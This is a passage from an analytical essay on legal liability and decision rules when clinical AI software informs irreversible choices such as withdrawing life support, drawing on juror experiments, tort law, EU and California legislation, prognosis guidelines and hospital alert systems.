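A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose ends up giving the nonstandard one, so the low scores in the second row reflect both the rejected advice and the nonstandard care. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the software's effect more clearly. In 2020 the standard dose scored 5.77 when the software had advised it and 4.55 when it hadn't, a difference of 1.22. The difference for the nonstandard dose was also 1.22 (5.09 against 3.87). Whether or not the doctor followed the advice, giving the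 standard dose instead of the nonstandard one added only 0.68. The American public seemed to care more about whether the doctor agreed with the software than about whether she gave standard care, which is not what Price and his colleagues' account of the law would suggest.

By 2023 these effects had shrunk to 0.42 for agreeing with the software and 0.29 for standard care. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to follow AI would strengthen as its use became more common. The two studies worded their questions differently, so the smaller effects may not reflect a change in attitudes, but the replication did not find the predicted increase.

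Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judged a doctor about the same whether she followed or rejected nonstandard advice, but their test could rule out only a fairly large difference, of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points. The German doctors rated the two doses almost identically when the software had recommended them, which suggests that a court's expert might excuse a nonstandard decision because software had recommended it.

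Radiologists face a related problem when software finds something they miss. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged it. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing such a finding could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong softened their judgement, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

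Bernstein and his colleagues then studied how radiologists work with the software. In the study, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors in two groups considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty if he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if he had reviewed it twice, even though he made the same mistake in both versions. According to AJMC (2026), the study can't predict real verdicts, and a second review might not help when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

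### Do jurors push doctors towards the machine?

To some extent they do, but the effect depends on what the software recommends. If it advises withdrawing treatment and the doctor does so, jurors' sympathy for people who follow software would help her if the family sued. If she continues treatment instead, she is taking the cautious course, and few families would sue over it. Her case differs from that of the doctor in the lowest-scoring version, who rejected standard advice to give five times the usual dose. The experiments suggest more strongly that courts might be too lenient with doctors who follow a bad recommendation to withdraw than that they would punish doctors who reject one.

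The radiology result matters most if the software favours continuing treatment and the doctor withdraws it anyway. She would then be like a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag, and the forecast in the record could count heavily against her. This would discourage doctors from withdrawing treatment against the software's advice, which seems useful when they could wait instead.

Error rates are harder to use in these cases than in radiology, where a radiologist's lawyer can show how often the software raises false alarms. Past withdrawals of treatment can make forecasting software look more accurate than it is, and the inflated figure would help a doctor who followed the forecast and hurt one who didn't.

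These were also short written cases, with no opposing experts or jury deliberation, and none concerned life support. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, but the woman's family would find that link the hardest thing to prove.

### Proving what the patient lost

Withdrawing the ventilator caused the woman's death, but compensation depends on what would have happened if she had stayed on it. If she would have died in intensive care two weeks later, a court would put a low value on the loss. To claim for a lost recovery, her family ordinarily has to show that she had a more than 50% chance of recovering, and her death has removed the best evidence of whether she would have.

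Suppose a hospital carelessly withdraws life support from 100 patients who each had a 16% chance of recovery. About 16 of them would have recovered. But no family can show that its relative had a better than 50% chance, so the hospital pays nothing.

Some courts avoid this result by compensating the lost chance. Each family would receive 16% of the full value of a recovery, and the hospital would pay in total for the 16 recoveries it prevented. Washington's Supreme Court allowed a similar claim in 1983, for a man whose chance of surviving lung cancer fell from 39% to 25% after a late diagnosis. Courts in California and England have refused to compensate lost chances in medical cases. Under German law, a doctor who made a gross error has to prove that it didn't cause the injury, which could help a family whose doctor ignored a blood test showing sedation.

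Any estimate of the lost chance would probably start with the software's forecast. The hospital's lawyer could offer the 8% figure as proof that the woman's chance was small. If past withdrawals had lowered that figure from 16%, the error that led to her death would also halve the compensation.

The family could respond with independent experts, because her scans and EEG recordings would still be available after her death. The specialists who reviewed the Pittsburgh deaths for Elmer and colleagues used such records. They so rarely agreed that a patient had even a 10% chance of recovery that sympathetic experts would seldom help a family show a chance above 50%.

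A family can't begin to do this unless it knows that the doctor used a forecast. Developers also update their software, so the same inputs might give a different percentage a year later. The hospital should therefore keep the version of the model, the inputs and an image of what the doctor saw. The family may have a separate complaint that it agreed to withdrawal because someone misinformed it, for example by presenting 8% as the chance with full treatment when that figure came largely from patients whose treatment had stopped.

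### Too much blame for one person, or none for anyone

When something goes wrong, the doctor who signed off on the decision is the easiest person to identify. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control, and so protects the technology and the people behind it. One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot handed control back to the crew. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

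*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes how a hospital could produce the same result. The hospital buys software that outperforms its doctors and asks them only to check the output. Because checking is quick, the hospital gives them more patients. Soon they only have time to accept what the software proposes, but the hospital can still say that a physician oversaw every decision. The paper calls such a doctor a "liability sponge", another phrase of Elish's, coined with Tim Hwang.

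A 2023 experiment, described in the California Assembly's (2026) analysis of AB 2575, shows why it can be unfair to blame the doctor for everything she approves. Clinicians diagnosing lung and heart conditions from X-rays were right 73% of the time without help and 62% of the time with a systematically biased model. The model therefore added 11 errors per 100 cases to the 27 clinicians would have made anyway, and explanations of its output didn't solve the problem. In a lawsuit over one of the 38 errors, it could be impossible to tell whether the software was responsible.

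The opposite worry is that everyone has an excuse. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the makers of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, so it may be unfair to hold them or its users responsible. In the woman's case, the developer could say it supplied only a probability, the hospital could say a doctor made the decision, and the doctor could say she couldn't inspect the model.

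I think this gap is smaller than it looks. People chose the training records, set the threshold, and decided how many patients the doctor would have that day. They can answer for those choices even if nobody could have predicted the 8%. It is harder to find out which choice changed the outcome. As a result, a doctor can take too much of the blame for one death while nobody answers for a fault that shows up only across a thousand patients.

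A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument, but Air Canada had tried a similar one. It told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had wrongly promised a passenger a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. Under AB 316, the injured person must still prove fault and causation.

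### Spreading the cost

One sensible principle is to place the cost on whoever could most easily have prevented the error.

| What went wrong on day 4 | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| A faulty link to the hospital's records showed the sedative as cleared | The hospital, perhaps with the developer |
| The model learned from patients whose treatment had stopped, and nobody warned the hospital | The developer |
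| The doctor had 90 seconds for the review | The hospital |
| The doctor saw the blood test and signed anyway | The doctor |

Families usually can't tell from outside who was at fault. There is a good case for letting them claim against the hospital first, because it chose the software, controls the staffing and holds the records. The hospital could then recover part of the money from the developer. But a hospital facing the whole bill might order its doctors to follow the software, hoping that juries will be more lenient. A developer can also defeat the arrangement by making the hospital agree in their contract not to claim anything back.

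Insurers already pay for much malpractice, and de Lazzaro and colleagues want insurance tailored to AI. An insurer could charge less to hospitals that store forecasts and audit overrides. But insurers learn about mistakes mainly from claims, and wrongful withdrawals seldom lead to claims, so premiums would be a poor measure of how often they happen.

New Zealand's no-fault scheme compensates people injured by medical treatment without requiring proof of negligence. A similar scheme would spare the doctor a trial over her conduct, but the family would still have to show how the treatment, or its withdrawal, had harmed the patient. For these deaths, a fund would work better if it paid in proportion to the lost chance of recovery. If it valued a recovery at £500,000 (an invented figure) and reviewers put the woman's chance at 16%, her family would receive £80,000.

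The review needn't be very expensive. The experts in Elmer and colleagues' study spent about 43 minutes in total on each death, but their estimates may not have been accurate enough to base payments on. A fund also weakens the incentive to be careful unless hospitals and developers with worse results pay more into it, though courts provide little incentive in these cases now.

### The clause in California's vetoed bill

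AB 2575, the bill on overrides that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have limited one way for developers and hospitals to shift liability to clinicians. Courts sometimes decide that a later event, called a superseding cause, was important enough to relieve an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. If the software had wrongly recorded the woman's sedative as cleared, its developer could argue that the doctor should have noticed the error, and that the doctor's failure to override the recommendation was a superseding cause of the death.

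The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have barred this argument for anyone who had "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" the system. The words "selected" and "deployed" would have extended the bar to hospitals, and might have extended it to doctors who chose software for their own practices. That could be one reason the California Medical Association opposed a bill that otherwise favoured clinicians.

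The clause would have done less than either side claimed. The bill's supporters said in a fact sheet that workers shouldn't "be held liable for any AI errors" when they use their professional judgement (quoted in California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). But the bill gave them no immunity from patients' lawsuits. Defendants could still have presented evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argued that the doctor was partly at fault. For example, if a jury had put 60% of the fault on the doctor and 40% on the developer, the clause would have stopped the developer from reducing its share to zero by arguing that the doctor's mistake was a superseding cause.

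The California Hospital Association warned that the bill would create "perverse liability incentives". A developer that can't blame the doctor does have more reason to withdraw a useful product, but it also has more reason to make errors easy to spot. The clause might have changed little in practice, since courts generally don't treat a later mistake as a superseding cause if it was foreseeable. After years of research on automation bias, a developer could hardly claim it didn't foresee that a busy doctor would accept a wrong recommendation. But the clause would have spared families from having to argue foreseeability case by case.

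### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. If a defect and a doctor's mistake together caused the harm, the doctor's share doesn't reduce what the developer owes, so in the invented 60–40 case the family could collect everything from the developer. The developer could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital or doctor under national law.

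Software already in use stays under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software counts as a product, though a substantial update can bring it under the new directive. A hospital that builds its own model may count as a manufacturer. If it only buys one, national law still governs its liability for negligence.

The new directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

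An accurate forecast of an 8% chance of recovery isn't defective just because the woman would have recovered. Her family would have a better argument if the developer had trained the model on patients whose doctors withdrew treatment, and sold it without a warning. The developer might reply that nobody could have discovered the problem with the scientific knowledge available when it released the software. The directive generally allows that defence, but researchers have been publishing on self-fulfilling forecasts for years. Even if the family proved a defect, they would still have to show that the woman was likely to recover, and a 16% chance probably isn't enough for the presumption of causation to help.

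The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing for negligence, partly by letting courts presume that the negligence had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The woman's family probably lost little, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person made the decision. Because of the doctor's signature, the directive would not have covered her death.

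## Whether irreversible acts need a different rule

The fact that an act can't be undone has more to do with when to decide than with who should decide. A hospital might still be drawn to a simple rule that lets software act alone when people can reverse the result and gives people the final say when they can't. If the woman's doctors had withdrawn life support by mistake, for example, no award of damages would have brought her back.

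### What another week is worth

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible act needs a stronger justification than a favorable average result. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area while its value was still uncertain. A planner who preserves the area can still develop it after learning more, but development can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the planner should subtract the value of that lost option from the expected benefit of developing, even if the planner isn't averse to risk. In the other paper, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose irreversible acts too often.

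The 8% forecast is an average of this kind. Suppose the woman values recovery at four times the harm of a failed attempt, so B = 4 and H = 1, and let stopping score 0. Committing to long-term treatment then scores

0.08 × 4 − 0.92 × 1 = −0.60

Stopping looks better, as it should for someone whose threshold is 20%.

Now add one more week of treatment as a third choice, at a cost of 0.1. In this invented example, tests at the end of the week will lower the forecast to 2% nine times in ten and raise it to 62% one time in ten. The average is still 8%, so the week doesn't improve her chances, but the doctors will know more about them. At 2% they would stop, which scores 0. At 62% they would continue, which scores 0.62 × 4 − 0.38 × 1 = 2.10. Waiting therefore scores

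0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2.10 − 0.1 = +0.11

This is better than either stopping now or committing to long-term treatment. The software's forecast was accurate and its threshold matched her values, but it recommended the wrong act because it compared only those two choices.

Waiting isn't worthwhile if the tests can't change the decision. If they could only move the forecast to 7% or 17%, the doctors would stop in either case, and the week would lower the score by 0.1 with no benefit. For a patient whose forecast is below her threshold, any test is worth at most p × B, because even a perfect test would let the doctors continue only for patients who were going to recover. That limit is 0.32 at a forecast of 8%, but only 0.08 at 2%, which is less than the 0.1 lost by waiting a week. If the forecast is 2% after the first week, no test could justify a second week on these values.

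A program can compare three choices as easily as two, so none of this favours a doctor over software. The Amsterdam system in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* already includes a one-week trial. But its twelve considerations don't include how much doctors expect to learn during the week, which largely determines whether a trial is worthwhile.

### When waiting closes an option

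The calculation assumes that the team can still stop at the end of the week, which may be false after a severe brain injury. Nolan, Sandroni, Cariou and colleagues (2025) explain in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* that the brain stem withstands a lack of oxygen better than the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain. A patient may therefore begin to breathe unaided, and to sleep and wake, without regaining awareness. Removing the ventilator would no longer end her life. Some researchers call the earlier period, while she still depends on intensive care, the "window of opportunity" for death.

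Dominic Wilkinson, a neonatologist and ethicist, described the resulting dilemma for newborns with brain injuries in 2011. Doctors who decide early have a less certain prognosis, but if they wait, the baby may no longer need the ventilator. Jenny Kitzinger and Celia Kitzinger (2013) interviewed 26 relatives of people with severe brain injuries, from 14 families. The relatives said the patient would not have wanted to be kept alive in that condition, and some called it a fate worse than death. The Kitzingers selected these interviews because the relatives held this view, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

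The share of cardiac arrest survivors left in a vegetative state, awake but unaware, seems to depend heavily on local practice. Nolan and colleagues cite a northern European study in which 1 of 243 survivors was in this state six months after the arrest, and an Italian study in which 61 of 195 were. The patients may have differed in other ways, but doctors in southern Europe have also been less inclined to withdraw treatment. A drawback of rarely withdrawing it is that some patients survive in a vegetative state.

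The risk can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose that when the forecast falls to 2%, the woman may already be breathing unaided and go on to survive in a state she would have refused. If that outcome scores −4, the negative of the score for recovery, waiting is worse than stopping now when the chance of it is just over 3% or higher. If it scores −1, the chance would have to exceed 12%.

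The option to stop may not close completely, because doctors can sometimes withdraw tube feeding later. In England, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, they needn't ask a court first if they and the family agree that continuing isn't in the patient's best interests. But death can take weeks after feeding stops, and some relatives who would accept switching off a ventilator can't accept withdrawing feeding. A family that could accept it has less to lose by waiting, so doctors should raise the subject before the week begins.

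The value of 0.1 given to the burden of waiting also needs examining. The woman might feel pain or distress that she can't show, and her family has another week of fear. Intensive care is expensive, and another patient may need the bed. If that patient lost three percentage points of her chance of recovery, and the hospital valued her recovery equally, the loss would be 0.12, which is more than the gain from waiting. Turning that patient away could also be irreversible. But this wouldn't give the woman on day 4 a reason to refuse treatment, so it belongs in an open rule for scarce beds and not in the burden of her week.

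### What guidelines require after cardiac arrest

Resuscitation Council UK's rule, which requires a wait of at least 72 hours and then at least two bad signs, comes from the European guidelines. According to Nolan and colleagues, three studies with 1,791 patients in total tested the 2021 version of the two-sign rule. None found a patient who recovered after the rule predicted a poor outcome, though the statistical uncertainty allowed for a false-positive rate of up to 3.7%. One study used a Korean registry in which doctors withdrew treatment from only 12 patients, so self-fulfilling forecasts can explain little of its result.

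The rule achieves this by leaving many cases open. In the validation studies, doctors who applied it classed almost half the patients as indeterminate, and 21% of those patients recovered. The woman on day 4 probably belongs to this group, because 8% is high for someone with two reliable signs. If, for example, 30% of comatose patients recover and half of the rest have two signs, a patient with two signs would have only about a 3% chance of recovery, even with a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

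Nolan and colleagues suggest observing and re-examining patients whose outcome is indeterminate. *The neurological phoenix*, a review of the guidelines, describes prolonged observation as required, which is stronger than their wording. Either way, the European scheme wouldn't support telling the woman's family on day 4 that a poor outcome was established. It would still allow the team to withdraw treatment for other reasons, such as good evidence that she would have refused it at these odds.

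The 2025 version adds signs of a good outcome, such as a normal blood level of neuron-specific enolase or movement in response to pain. In one study, 104 patients had one bad sign and at least one good sign, and 33 of them (32%) had a good outcome at six months. Software that received only the bad signs would miss the evidence that these patients might recover.

In three studies that Nolan and colleagues cite, between 22% and 34% of the patients who woke did so late, at least 48 hours after sedation stopped. Between 73% and 90% of these patients had a good neurological outcome. The last patients woke on days 11, 12 and 23, so a one-week wait would have missed some of them. But the chance of waking falls as the coma continues, and patients who wake late generally do worse than those who wake early.

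Waiting can also lose information if the team does its tests at the wrong time. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* reports that a highly malignant EEG appears in about half of the patients with a poor outcome at 12 hours, 30% at 24 hours, 20% at 36 hours and only 10% after the first week. MRI scans are most useful between days 2 and 7. The team should therefore collect the results on schedule even though it draws its conclusion later. Nolan and colleagues advise against relying on the EEG in the first 24 hours, when it is more likely to be wrong.

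Hospitals can also shorten the wait through their choice of sedative. Nolan and colleagues suggest allowing at least five half-lives for sedatives to clear, usually 24 hours or more even for short-acting propofol, and much longer if the kidneys or liver are failing. In a study of 460 patients, a propofol-based drug combination greatly reduced the odds of late waking compared with a midazolam-based one. A better choice of sedative could make a few days' observation more informative with little downside.

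The waiting period depends on the injury. American guidelines advise waiting at least 48 hours after a brain bleed before starting to withdraw life support, Kusterbeck reports. Nina Massad, the neurologist who worries about the use of severity scores, wants hospitals to add a "prognostic pause" before any withdrawal. PulmCCM's *Post-Cardiac Arrest*, a newsletter article, criticizes the American cardiac arrest guidelines for only listing prognostic factors, while the European ones provide an algorithm. An algorithm is easier to audit because a reviewer can check each step against the patient's record.

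Doctors often don't wait 72 hours. Nolan and colleagues cite a study of nine American hospitals in which the rate of withdrawal for neurological reasons within that time ranged from 20% to 60%. The rate was lower where neurologists saw patients more often. Requiring a neurologist's opinion before early withdrawal might therefore reduce it more than repeating the 72-hour rule would, though hospitals that consult neurologists may also be more careful in other ways.

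### Treatment with an end date

Observation can continue for weeks because nobody wants to raise the subject again. A time-limited trial prevents this by setting a review date in advance. Timothy Quill and Robert Holloway (2011) described it as an agreement between clinicians and a patient or family to use certain treatments for a defined period and judge the result by agreed outcomes.

For the woman on day 4, the team and her daughter might agree to continue treatment for seven days after her sedatives have cleared, then repeat the examination, EEG and scan. Obeying a simple command would count as improvement. If two reliable signs of a poor outcome appeared, they would discuss stopping. They would also agree in advance on what to do if the results were still unclear, because that is likely enough to plan for.

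Kusterbeck reports that Stuart Finder, an ethicist at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, would ask families how much treatment the patient would endure in the hope of a minimally acceptable outcome, and what chance of success she would find acceptable. The answers could help set the terms for treatment, and the second is the patient's threshold for the chance of success.

There is less evidence for time-limited trials than their popularity suggests. Chang, Neville and colleagues (2021) trained doctors at three public hospitals in California to use them for critically ill patients with advanced disease, and compared 113 patients before the training with 96 afterwards. The share of families who had a formal meeting rose from 60% to 96%. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days. About 58% of patients died in hospital in both periods.

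This suggests that an agreed trial can shorten intensive care without increasing deaths. But the study was small and not randomised, and it aimed to reduce treatment that didn't help. It doesn't show that a trial prevents doctors from stopping treatment too early for a comatose patient who might recover. A fixed end date could even lead them to stop treating someone who would have woken on day 12. The team should be able to extend the trial for a specific reason, such as kidney failure that has slowed the clearance of the patient's sedatives.

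### Software that calls a team

Hospitals have already automated some acts that people can easily reverse. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues (2026, *NEJM AI*) evaluated one example at 11 hospitals in New Jersey, where software called the Epic Deterioration Index estimates which patients are likely to get much worse. Every 15 minutes, the software recalculates a score from 31 items in each patient's record. A score above 60 sends an alert to the phones of the rapid response team, which treats patients who are suddenly deteriorating (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

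No doctor has to approve the alert, but Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the team then examines the patient and decides what to do. If the alert is false, the team loses some time but discovers the mistake, which nobody can do after withdrawing treatment from someone who might have recovered.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the group that runs the hospitals, reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients:

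| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in which a rapid response team was called | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care didn't rise significantly. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The unadjusted figures imply a fall of about 24%, probably in part because the patients were less ill.

The study compared patients before and after the change, so it can't show how many deaths the alerts themselves prevented. The hospitals also trained staff and raised awareness of deterioration, and the researchers credit the combination. Death rates might have been falling anyway. The score that defines "high-risk" depends partly on nurses' assessments, so if trained nurses recorded more observations, some less seriously ill patients might have crossed the threshold of 60, lowering the high-risk group's death rate without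 saving anyone. Hospital deaths can also fall if more dying patients leave for a hospice.

The people who ran the programme also helped to evaluate it. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical and quality officer, is a co-author. In Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, six months into the rollout, he called the early results a compelling reason to embrace the tool. These ties to the programme are a reason to want an independent trial, though they don't make the later figures wrong.

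Studies with stronger designs give some support to alerts of this kind. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* tested the same index on four wards of one hospital by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be similar. Emergencies and transfers to intensive care were about ten percentage points less common among patients just above the threshold, though with wide uncertainty. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a randomised trial of a different system, based on nurses' records, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. According to the same summary, warning systems based on physical measurements have had mixed results.

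Withholding an alert can cause irreversible harm, even though sending one is reversible. Pennic notes that the New Jersey software doesn't send an alert for patients who are already receiving comfort care. This is sensible for patients who have chosen comfort care and wouldn't want a team to rescue them. But if someone enters "comfort care" in the wrong patient's record, the software won't alert the team, and that patient may die of something treatable. The software can safely send alerts without approval, but a person should confirm the entry that switches them off.

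### Matching the checks to the act

A hospital could set several levels of authority instead of a single rule for all software.

| Level | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The software acts alone | A mistake is cheap, and staff will soon see it and correct it | Calling a rapid response team |
| One clinician approves | A mistake could do serious harm, but delay is dangerous | Starting treatment for suspected sepsis |
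| Two clinicians approve independently | Nobody can correct the act, and there is time to check | Withdrawing life support when the family agrees |
| Someone outside the team reviews the decision | The team and family disagree, the patient has nobody to speak for her, or another patient needs the bed | Withdrawing life support when the daughter objects |

Requiring the most approvals for every irreversible act would cause harmful delays in emergencies. A newborn with a perforated bowel may need an operation within hours, and a donated liver doesn't last long outside the body. Formulas can also play a large role in irreversible decisions, as they do in the liver waiting list, though surgeons still decide whether to accept a particular organ.

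The third level depends on the second clinician's independence. Suppose each clinician would miss 20% of the software's wrong recommendations to withdraw. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. But if both had read the same pessimistic forecast first, the second might miss 80% of the errors the first missed. Together they would miss 16%, which is little better than one clinician alone. Britain already requires two doctors to carry out the tests for brain death, but they do so together. When the decision rests on a forecast, the second doctor should work separately from both the first doctor and the software.

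Extra approvals also delay sound decisions. If each clinician wrongly objected to 10% of correct recommendations, two working independently would delay 19% of them. For withdrawal on day 4, this would usually mean a few more days of treatment, which is often acceptable. The delay is harder to justify for a patient who is close to breathing unaided and had told her family that she dreaded surviving without awareness.

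For that patient, the hospital would need a faster version of the same check, with a second doctor available within a day. When a time-limited trial of life support ends, the hospital should also require reasons for continuing as well as for stopping. Otherwise, a rule meant to prevent one irreversible mistake could keep her on the ventilator until it was too late to prevent the other.
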